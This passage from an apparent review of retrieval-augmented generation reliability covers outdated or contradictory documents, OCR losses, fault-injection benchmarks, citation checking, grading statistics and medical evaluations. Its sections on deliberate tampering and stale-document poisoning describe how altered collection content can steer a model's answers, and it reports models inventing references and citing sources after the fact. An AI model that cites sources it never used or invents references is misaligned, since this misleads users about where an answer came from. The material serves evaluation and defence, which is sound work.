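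Even a clean test is of little use without a good baseline. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Materials Modelling*, used four language models to predict the mechanical properties of ten plastic filter membranes from their pore size, thickness, porosity and water repellency. They gave each model the data for nine membranes and asked it to predict the tenth, repeating this for each membrane. They used no retrieval because there were few enough cases to give the model all nine. They compared the models with partial least squares, a standard regression method for small datasets.

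The language models and the regression did not differ significantly on stiffness or strength. For elongation, which is how far a membrane stretches before it breaks, the best language models cut the mean error from 11.6 percentage points to 5.2. But Cao and colleagues gave the language models all nine membranes, while they fitted each regression to a random resample of the nine, which on average contains only about six different ones. The resampling also helps explain why the regression's results varied much more between runs.

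The paper lists the measurements for all ten membranes, so simpler baselines are easy to calculate. Predicting each membrane's elongation as the average of the other nine gives a mean error of 10.1 points, which is better than the regression. A straight line fitted to porosity alone gives 5.1 points, about the same as the best language models. Choosing porosity after seeing the data favours this baseline a little, but there is still no clear evidence that the language models' wider knowledge helped.

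The alloy results need a similar check. Lookman and colleagues' baseline was a neural network with six hidden layers, which may fit a few hundred alloys poorly. A better baseline for testing whether the language model adds anything is an average of the retrieved alloys' measured strengths, with more weight given to the most similar alloys.

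## When the collection is outdated, contradictory or tampered with

Better search can't correct an error in the documents. Suppose a factory raises the waiting time in its procedure for restarting a cooling pump from 10 minutes to 30, but leaves the old file in the folder that the system searches. The old and new files match a worker's question almost equally well because they differ only in that number. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a similar example, a policy amended from 30 days to 60, and notes that a retriever can't distinguish the versions without information about time.

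On a widely discussed subject, other documents would probably contradict the old figure. Suppose 10% of the documents on a subject contain the same error, the retriever returns five of them at random, and the model follows the majority. The answer is then wrong less than 1% of the time. If the collection has only one document on the subject, with the same 10% chance of an error, the answer is wrong 10% of the time. A model that learned nothing about this pump in training also has little basis for rejecting the old figure.

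### Outdated versions

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official advice or rules had changed. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent that had made courts defer to federal agencies for four decades. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly without retrieved text and added one outdated document to the prompt.

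In one test, a Qwen model then got 37% of these questions wrong and a Llama model 30%. The rates rose to 75% and 66% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. The higher rates may be closer to ordinary practice, since RAG prompts typically tell the model to answer from the passages. However, each document was little more than a recommendation with a year, and a full document might contain more clues to its age.

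### Missing documents

A collection can also be out of date because nobody has added the new document. Chen and colleagues point out that the search still returns the closest passages, so there is no empty result to show that the document is missing.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models with an outdated copy of the wiki for the computer game Minecraft. The copy dated from March 2025, and 300 of the questions concerned later additions. On average, the models admitted that they lacked the answer to these questions 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% of the time with a single search. Allowing up to two more searches lowered the figure to 46.4% and raised accuracy on answerable questions by less than a percentage point.

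Some models denied that the new item existed. Asked about copper horse armour, one called it an unrecognised item that gives no protection. A factory's system could make the same mistake about a newly installed valve. The prompt didn't warn the models that the game might contain newer items, which might have helped. *CLADE* (2026) adds that an accurate but only partly relevant passage can also lead a model to answer when it should abstain.

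*Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (Rossi, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for the shipbuilder Fincantieri on the company's troubleshooting manuals and found that removing a single entry led to many more wrong answers. The 25 questions used the manuals' own terms and named the right document. With complete manuals, 8% of the answers were wrong. This rose to 52% when the remedy was deleted but the description of the symptoms remained, and to 60% when the whole entry was deleted. The 60% figure is less certain because some other results for deleted entries add up to more than 100%.

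### Contradictory sources

Two documents can contradict each other even if both are current. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) checked guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs used in diabetes, for logical conflicts and found that 90.6% of the conflicts arose only for patients with several diseases. Each guideline may be right for patients who have only the disease it covers, so deleting one would not solve the problem.

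It is harder to say how much contradictions lower the quality of answers. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) asked five models about medicines, gave them research abstracts from 1975 to 2025, and compared the answers with official Australian leaflets. They report that word overlap with the leaflets fell by an average of 18.2% when they replaced the most relevant abstracts with the most contradictory ones, but the figures in their results table average only about 12%. Overlap fell by about 9% even with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of the fall probably came from using less relevant text. Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether medical advice is correct.

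### Scanning errors

Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns scanned pages into text, can introduce errors. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract in which someone had crossed out a 90-day deadline and a $5,000 daily penalty and replaced them with 60 days and $2,000. The OCR software read every character correctly but lost the crossing-out, so the text contained both deadlines and both penalties. The language model's answer attributed the contradiction to drafting errors.

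The team tested ten OCR systems on 570 industrial documents. On pages where colour, underlining or crossing-out carried meaning, OCR accuracy averaged 82.9%, but only about 53% of the answers based on the text were correct. Watermarked pages had similar OCR accuracy (80.5%), yet 90.2% of the answers were correct, because a model can often work out a damaged word from its neighbours. Very long pages, such as receipts, had the lowest OCR accuracy (23.6%) and the fewest correct answers (42.6%). A developer who checks only the character error rate could therefore miss the most serious losses.

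### Which faults cost the most accuracy

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, compared four faults under the same conditions. The faults were a wrong answer in place of the right one, an added sentence asserting a different answer, a mistyped number, and added off-topic text. They took 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and turned each into a short reference article that stated the right answer. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 faulty versions of each article, one for each fault at each of three levels of severity. Including the original articles, the collection had 182,546 documents.

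Five models answered 700 of the questions, with five retrieved passages per question. The researchers used filters to limit each search to one fault at one severity, so the index and the retriever stayed the same. This table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severities.

| Passages | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
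| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Wrong answer | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Added contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Mistyped number | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Off-topic text | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| All versions mixed | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

Wrong answers in the articles lowered accuracy by 25 to 71 points compared with clean articles, and all five models then did worse than with no passages. Contradictions lowered accuracy by 10 to 67 points. A test on clean articles would not have revealed these differences, because the models all scored almost the same on them. Closed-book accuracy was also a poor guide to how much accuracy a model would lose. Without passages, Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6, but it lost far more accuracy when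 the articles were wrong.

Severity mattered little for wrong answers, but for contradictions the middle level was the most damaging for four of the five models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% at that level and about 56% at the other two. Claude 3 Haiku set the severity by following written instructions, and no one checked the levels, so this pattern may reflect its writing more than how plausible the errors were.

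Mistyped numbers had a small effect, but they could matter more in technical work. Those articles still named the right option, so a model could choose it despite the wrong figure. A worker who asks for a pressure limit needs the figure itself, and a typing error in it makes the answer wrong.

The results for the mixed collection also overstate how well the models handle faulty text. The models answered 75% to 95% of the questions correctly even though about 79% of the passages retrieved from the collection were faulty. But 10 of the 13 versions of each article still contained the right answer, so this doesn't show that models can resist a false majority. The models had probably also seen many of the exam questions in training, so they could draw on more knowledge than they would have about one factory's pump.

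### Clean, false and mixed evidence

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, proposes a protocol that separates errors caused by retrieved passages from gaps in a model's knowledge. Each model first answered 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, without retrieved passages. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Each model then answered the questions it had got right again, this time with three passages. The override rate is the share of these answers that became wrong.

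The clean passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones in a confident encyclopedic style. The models were prompted to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two clean, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One clean, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

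Even with clean passages, more than a third of the correct answers became wrong. The effect of the false text is therefore the increase from the first row, which is 19 points for GPT-4o (14 more wrong answers out of 74) and about 15 for Llama. Yigit-Sert chose the clean passages by automatic search, so some may not have contained the answer.

Both models worded their wrong answers more assertively when given false passages, which suggests that these errors differed from those made with clean passages. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer 0 (hedged), 1 (neutral) or 2 (assertive). GPT-4o's average was 1.17 points higher with one false passage than with three clean ones, and 1.61 points higher with three false passages. For Llama, the increases were 0.87 and 1.59.

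The scale ends at 2, so an increase of 1.61 means GPT-4o's wrong answers with clean passages averaged at most 0.39. Most of them must have been hedged, perhaps because the passages were incomplete. With false passages, the models stated errors as facts, for example that the human brain has 97 billion neurons instead of 86 billion. The override rates alone may therefore understate the harm from false text. However, the ratings were subjective and the samples were small.

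### Deliberate tampering

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can sometimes change a system's answers by controlling content that the system takes in, without access to the model or the user's question. In a small collection, an altered document may be the only one on its subject.

Anyone who can edit the collection can therefore change the system's answers. This includes anyone who can edit a supplier's web pages or files in a shared folder, if the system imports them automatically. To guard against both tampering and honest mistakes, an organisation can limit who adds documents, have a second person approve changes, and keep a record of each change along with the earlier version. It can also log which passages each answer used, so that staff can trace a false answer to its source.

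In the survey, 42 of the 64 studies mainly about attacks deal with content altered before the search, but only 4 of the 56 studies on defences cover methods that act at that stage. Many of the other defences look for unusual text after the search, which works poorly if the false text is fluent and fits the collection.

### Validity dates and source ranking

A publication date is not enough for a model to judge whether a document still applies. Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same historical recommendation in 50 cases and dated the question either before or after the recommendation lapsed. When the models had only the dates, their answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the recommendation stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.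 The smaller models improved less.

Someone should therefore add a label such as "replaced on 1 March 2025" to the old pump procedure. Regulations often state when they take effect, but *TimelyRAG* (2026) notes that such information is harder to find in documents that don't follow this convention. In a collection of a few hundred documents, staff can record it by hand.

The system can then filter the search by version. Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, built such a system and tested it on software documentation. It answered all 20 questions about a specific version correctly, compared with 55% for ordinary retrieval. Across all 100 questions, it scored 90% compared with 58%, but with a small Llama model the scores were only 55% and 47%. A worker asking about the pump probably won't name a version, so the system needs a default, usually the version in force today.

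Keeping only the newest documents can remove information that people still need, such as the procedure for an older pump that a factory still runs. *NuggetIndex* (2026) stores short facts, each with the period in which it is valid. On questions drawn from Wikipedia's revision history, it reduced the share of answers with inconsistent facts from 16.1% to 7.2%. Keeping only the latest snapshot almost eliminated inconsistencies but retrieved none of the required facts.

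Ranking newer sources higher is a weaker safeguard. When Ahmed and colleagues did this for sets of one current and two outdated documents, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell by only 4.6 to 10.0 points. The benefit depended on accurate dates, because wrong ones could favour the outdated document. Copying an old file to a new server might give it a recent date. Ranking by authority would not separate the two pump procedures, because the same factory issued both.

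### Agreement checks and visible conflicts

Some systems accept a claim only if several passages support it. Xu and colleagues observe that this assumes good evidence outweighs bad. That assumption fails if a factory has copied an outdated waiting time into its training slides and a wall checklist. Agreement between documents is therefore useful evidence only if they have independent origins.

Agreement checks fail when only one authoritative document exists, as is common for a company's own equipment. The system must either leave the question unanswered or use the document without checking it against a second source for errors. So someone who knows the equipment has to verify the critical values before the document enters the collection.

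When retrieved documents disagree, the system can show both passages with their dates and version numbers instead of choosing one. The worker could then see that the 30-minute procedure replaced the 10-minute one. This works only if the search finds both passages and the model or a separate check notices the conflict. Rossi and colleagues recommend always showing the sources, which lets an operator spot missing or extra steps even when the system detects no problem. A worker who reports the conflict also gives the document's owner a reason to withdraw the old file.

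## How unsupported and incorrect answers are counted

An answer can be supported by the retrieved text and still be incorrect, for example when it follows a factory's outdated pump procedure. A statement can also be true without any support in the retrieved text. Graders therefore have to check whether each statement is supported by that text and whether it is correct.

### Scoring an answer statement by statement

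The grader first splits the answer into statements that can each be true or false. "Wait 30 minutes, then restart the pump with the outlet valve closed" contains at least two, one about the time and one about the valve. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, call these atomic claims and use a language model to extract them. The grader then checks whether the retrieved passages support each statement, and whether the statement agrees with a trusted source that doesn't depend on the search, such as the procedure currently in force.

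Suppose a system answers a question about restarting the pump in ten statements. The developer then tells the model to use only the retrieved passages, some of which come from the old procedure, and the model gives a new answer, also in ten statements.

| Statements | Original prompt | Passages only |
|---|---|---|
| True and supported | 5 | 6 |
| True but unsupported | 3 | 0 |
| False but supported | 1 | 3 |
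| False and unsupported | 1 | 1 |
| All unsupported | 4 | 1 |
| All incorrect | 2 | 4 |

The share of unsupported statements falls from 40% to 10%, while the share of incorrect ones rises from 20% to 40%. A paper could report either share as its "hallucination rate". *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* defines hallucinations as factually incorrect statements, so by its definition the new prompt made the system worse. Under a definition that covers both faults, like the one in a legal study discussed later, the rate would fall from 50% to 40%.

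Error rates per statement look much lower than error rates per answer. If 2% of statements are wrong and the errors are independent, about 18% of ten-statement answers contain at least one error. The rate per answer matters more for someone following a procedure.

Some evaluations score whole sentences instead. In the TREC RAG Track, an annual comparison of systems with graders from the US standards institute NIST, a sentence earns 1 point if its cited passage fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer with one partly supported sentence, one fully supported sentence and one without a citation. Precision is the 1.5 points divided by the two citations, or 75%, and recall is the 1.5 points divided by the three sentences, or 50%. A system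 that rarely cites anything can have high precision, so readers need both figures.

### Whether a source exists, supports the statement and was used

A citation can fail because its source doesn't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked web addresses cited by ten commercial models and research agents. Depending on the model, 5–18% of the addresses did not work. They classified 3–13% as invented because the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of them. The archive misses some real pages, so a few of these may once have existed. In a system with a fixed collection, a short program can catch invented sources by comparing each citation with the source identifiers in the prompt.

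A cited source can be real and still not support the statement it is attached to. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports, then used a language model to compare each statement with the page it cited. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right subject, but the share of statements the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

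Onweller and colleagues call this last measure factual accuracy, but it measures support, since a true statement that is missing from the page counts as a failure. The results may also overstate the number of failures, because the program that extracted the citations applied each one to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, whether or not it was meant to cover them.

Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered the support rate from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a quick look at the sources would not have revealed the decline.

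A model can cite a source that supports its answer without having used it. It may answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call post-rationalisation. If the model recalled the pump's waiting time from training, it may keep giving the old figure after the factory updates the procedure.

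To test for this, Wallat and colleagues copied a few words of a model's answer into a retrieved passage the model had not cited, then asked the question again. When Command R+ (104 billion parameters) repeated its original statement, it cited the altered passage 57% of the time.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a more careful version on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and counted every case, whether or not the copied words reappeared. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of statements on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on other web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary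 instead. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan also showed why such tests need a control. In another version, they added the words to a passage the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time, but the rate was 100% without the added words, so the high rate is not evidence that the words caused the citations.

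None of these figures measures the share of citations that models attach after producing the answer. The altered passage contains the added words, so citing it may be partly reasonable, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. A citation that doesn't move may also have been attached after the answer. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), researchers can't tell from inputs and outputs alone whether this happened and have to examine the model's internal computation. Altering values in copies of the documents, as in the test for knowledge conflicts, is still a useful check.

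### Experts, entailment models and language-model judges

Experts can judge both support and truth, but they are slow and they disagree. To measure their reliability, researchers have two experts grade the same statements independently and calculate Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each mark 90% of statements as supported, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

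*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) found that human graders sometimes overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also sometimes marked a statement as supported when the passage contained nothing relevant, perhaps because they already knew the statement was true. The guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) address overlooked support by telling graders to search for paraphrases as well as exact words.

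Entailment models are smaller programs trained to classify whether one text follows from another. Researchers validate them on pairs of texts that people have labelled. They are cheap to run and give the same result each time, but they check only whether the source supports the answer, so an accurate quotation from an outdated manual will pass. Haque and colleagues describe FactCC, an early example, as weak when a statement depends on several sentences. SummaC, a later model, combines results across sentences. MiniCheck, a small model trained on synthetic errors, reportedly matches GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost. Developers should still test such a model on their own field's abbreviations, tables and units.

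A language-model judge receives the statement, the passage and written instructions. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with NIST's human graders on 6,742 pairs from 22 topics, each a sentence and the passage it cited.

| Grader | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% |

Human graders and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. On 14 other topics, where the graders could see GPT-4o's label first, agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase probably came from graders deferring to the label, so people who validate a model judge should grade before they see its decisions.

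The human labels were not always better than GPT-4o's. Another person regraded 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the original human grader had disagreed, and sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original grader about a third. But this was only one person, and a judge can agree with human graders and still be wrong.

Model judges are more reliable for ranking systems than for finding individual errors. GPT-4o ranked the TREC systems in much the same order as people did, and Upadhyay and colleagues found the same for an open OpenAI model in 2025. On single answers, agreement can be poor even when average scores are close. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a policy chatbot for students. GPT-5.4 gave its answers an average support score of 1.67 out of 2 and people gave 1.63, but agreement (kappa) was only 0.40. For correctness, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.44 and people gave 1.24,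 with a kappa of 0.14.

Judges may also favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, or answers from their own model family. A judge deciding whether a source supports a statement may be influenced by whether the statement is true, as GPT-4o was in the toothache example. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) sensibly validates judges by comparing their agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

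Errors by the judge can make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose a judge catches 60% of unsupported statements and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. If a developer halves the true rate of unsupported statements from 10% to 5%, the measured rate falls only from 10.5% to 7.8%.

### What 50 answers can show

If a system makes no errors in 50 answers, its true error rate could still be about 6%. A system with error rate p gets all n answers right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, and 3/50 is 6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 answers without an error.

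With two errors in 50, the observed rate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. The usual textbook formula, which assumes a bell-shaped distribution, gives −1.4% to 9.4%, and an error rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against that formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, on which the formula relies.)

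Counting statements instead of answers makes a test look larger than it is. Statements in the same answer tend to fail together, because one missed passage can spoil several of them. The effective number of independent statements is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where N is the total number of statements, m the number per answer, and ρ the correlation between errors in the same answer. Fifty answers with ten statements each contain 500 statements, but if ρ is 0.3, they are worth only about 135 independent ones. Khan and Bhuyan allowed for this by resampling whole questions when they calculated their confidence intervals. In a small collection, different questions may also depend on the same page, which reduces the effective number further.

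Small samples also make it hard to validate a language model as a judge. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), agreement between language models and a legal expert often reached a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4, but these values were unreliable because there were only 30 documents.

### The same questions with and without retrieval

A paired test like Pandey's can show how much retrieval contributed, because only the retrieved passages change between the two runs. Comparing two products doesn't isolate that contribution, since they may differ in their language model, instructions, documents and search. A buyer may still need to compare the products to choose between them.

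Pairing also makes a small test more informative because both conditions use the same questions, so neither gets a harder set. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without retrieval and 72 with it, because retrieval corrects 16 answers and spoils 4. If retrieval made no difference, an answer would be as likely to be corrected as spoiled, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur only about 1% of the time. If the two scores came from separate sets of 100 questions, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

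Refusals can weaken a paired comparison. Khan and Bhuyan gave the original Qwen model and the three agents the same prompt and passages, but the models declined to answer 15% to 52% of the questions, depending on the model and question set. The final comparison therefore covered somewhat different questions for each model.

### Common design faults

In many studies, researchers write the test questions from the documents the system will search. Such questions often copy the document's wording, as some of STELLA's did, which makes the passage too easy to find. They also always have an answer in the collection. If the answer key comes from the same document, any mistake in that document is counted as correct, and the test measures whether the document supports an answer instead of whether the answer is true. Collecting real questions before choosing the documents avoids the first two problems,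 and having an expert write the key from independent sources avoids the third.

Graders who know which answers used retrieval may trust those answers more, or check them more strictly. Removing the citations before grading for correctness helps, but an answer's style can still reveal that it used retrieval, and blinding failed in a clinical study described in the next section. Researchers can ask graders to guess which answers used retrieval and report how often the guesses were right. They need to grade support in a separate round, because those graders have to see the sources.

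The treatment of abstentions can reverse a result. Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75 | 57 |
| Wrong | 15 | 3 |
| Declined | 10 | 40 |

A scores higher than B, 75% to 57%, if refusals count as failures, but lower, 85% to 97%, if they count as successes. A study should report all three rows, separately for questions that can and cannot be answered from the collection.

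Haque and colleagues cite a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to give partial credit for "I don't know". Subtracting points for wrong answers has a similar effect. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, A scores 75 − 15c and B scores 57 − 3c. B scores higher when c exceeds 1.5, so an organisation has to decide how harmful a wrong answer is before it can say which system is better.

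## Evidence from medicine

Two detailed studies of retrieval in medicine reached almost opposite results. In one, models that searched a huge medical library gave slightly worse answers than the same models without it. In the other, models that searched a single cancer guideline made far fewer false or invented claims. The designs differ in several ways, and smaller clinical studies help show which differences matter.

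### A broad medical library

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 200 questions. Half came from patients on an online consultation platform, and half were modelled on the US medical licensing exam. For each question, a retriever built for biomedical text returned 16 passages. It searched 23.9 million articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, along with Wikipedia, 18 textbooks, other teaching material and clinical guidelines.

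Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements. They checked whether each passage supported any statement that a complete answer must contain, which passages the models cited, and whether the answers were true and complete.

Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and together they covered 33% of the required statements. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. The search did worse on the exam-style questions, whose long case histories contain many details that can match the wrong articles.

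The models also made poor use of what the search found. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer, and Llama cited 1.2 and 1.6. Of Llama's references, 38% were to sources outside the retrieved passages. The team could not find 77% of those sources online, so nearly three in ten of Llama's references may have been invented.

The table shows how the answers changed with retrieval, in percentage points.

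| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without a false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every required statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Required statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

The share of GPT-4o's answers with no false statements fell from 68% to 62% with retrieval, a net loss of 12 answers out of 200. The models ran with some randomness, so a few answers would have changed anyway. If 40 answers changed in either direction, a net change of at least 12 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The experts also agreed only moderately on which statements were false. The study is therefore better evidence that this kind of retrieval didn't help than that it did harm.

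Some errors clearly came from the retrieved passages. When asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at once, GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg, probably because several of the retrieved studies used that as a standard adult dose. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character. Retrieval also changed GPT-4o's assessment of a patient's level of the hormone prolactin from normal to abnormal, because a passage gave a lower limit that did not fit the case.

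Kim and colleagues then added two steps. Before the search, the model drafts an answer, which the system uses as its query. After the search, a small model trained on the experts' relevance labels removes irrelevant passages. The team tested these steps on five sets of multiple-choice questions, not on the 200 questions the experts had assessed. The table shows Llama's accuracy with the number of passages, between 1 and 32, that gave the best result.

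| Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | With both extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MMLU (medical) | 73.8% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

Most of the largest gain, 12 points on MedMCQA, came from ordinary retrieval, which gave Llama 9.2 points when it received 32 passages. The extra steps helped most on MedQA, where ordinary retrieval had slightly lowered accuracy. With both steps, GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but nothing on the other three sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93%. All these gains are a little larger than a developer should expect, because the best number of passages was chosen after the results were known.

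### One cancer guideline

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions about the 156-page German guideline on cancer of the mouth. Each model answered with and without retrieval. The retrieval system combined keyword and embedding search, reranked the top 20 passages and put the five highest-ranked in the prompt. Recall at 5 was 92%.

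Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer. The grading prompt omitted which model had written the answer and whether that model had used retrieval. Claude Sonnet 5 also flagged any answer with a hallucination, which the team defined as an invented detail or a claim that contradicts the reference answer or established knowledge. The hallucination rate therefore mainly reflects incorrect statements, not unsupported ones.

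| Model | Hallucination, no retrieval | Hallucination, retrieval | Accuracy, no retrieval | Accuracy, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 4.08 | 4.44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 3.40 | 4.34 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 3.52 | 4.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 3.62 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 4.18 | 4.48 |

Across the five models, the share of flagged answers fell from 42% (106 of 250) to 4% (10 of 250). When the team gave DeepSeek the right section of the guideline directly, the judge flagged none of its answers. In smaller tests, the share fell from 32% to 1% on 25 further questions about the same guideline, and from 40% to 4% on 20 questions about a guideline on jaw necrosis.

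Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points, mostly in the three models that had scored lowest without retrieval. The increases for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant, perhaps because these models were already close to the top of the scale. This pattern was weaker on the 25 further questions, where DeepSeek and Mistral each gained 1.24 points and GPT-5 gained 0.64.

Three surgeons also rated the answers. Vollmer and colleagues had removed the citations to hide which answers used retrieval, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Their ratings may therefore partly reflect what they expected of retrieval. The team relies more on the automated judge, but acknowledges that its scores may have the same bias because the team had checked them against the surgeons' ratings.

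Retrieval shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264, so a preference for long answers can't explain the judge's results. Shorter answers leave less room for errors, but the fall in hallucinations remained large after the team adjusted for length.

The size of the fall in hallucinations is less certain than its direction. In an earlier round, the surgeons used a similar definition but flagged far fewer answers. They found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, whereas the judge later found them in 36%. In the surgeons' round, a custom version of GPT-5 with access to the guideline hallucinated in 7.3% of its answers, a higher rate than three of the four models without retrieval. Vollmer and colleagues do not consider the two sets of rates directly comparable. The later test is the better guide to the effect of retrieval because it is paired.

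### Why the two results differ

The search usually found the right text in the guideline, with 92% recall, but often missed it in the library, where coverage was 33%. Recall and coverage are different measures, but that alone can't explain such a large gap. A guideline consists mostly of recommendations, while a research article may discuss the right drug without giving any advice for the patient who asked.

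Kim and colleagues' results support this explanation. Among required statements supported by a passage that the model cited, the share GPT-4o included rose from 68.2% without retrieval to 71.7% with it, and Llama's share rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among statements that no passage supported, GPT-4o's share fell from 64.2% to 62.1% and Llama's from 51.3% to 44.8%. Counting only cited passages somewhat favours retrieval, since a model is more likely to cite a passage if it has used the statement.

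Retrieval from a broad collection can improve accuracy. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025), a review of 70 studies, describes work by Xiong and colleagues on 7,663 multiple-choice questions. Retrieval from several medical and general sources raised GPT-4's average accuracy from 73.4% to 80.0% and GPT-3.5's from 60.7% to 71.6%, but the improvement was clear on only two of the five question sets.

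Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested the effect of the sources more directly. They put 130 neurology questions to three versions of Perplexity, a commercial search assistant. Each version answered every question four times using the whole web and four times using only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Two neurologists graded the answers without knowing which condition each came from.

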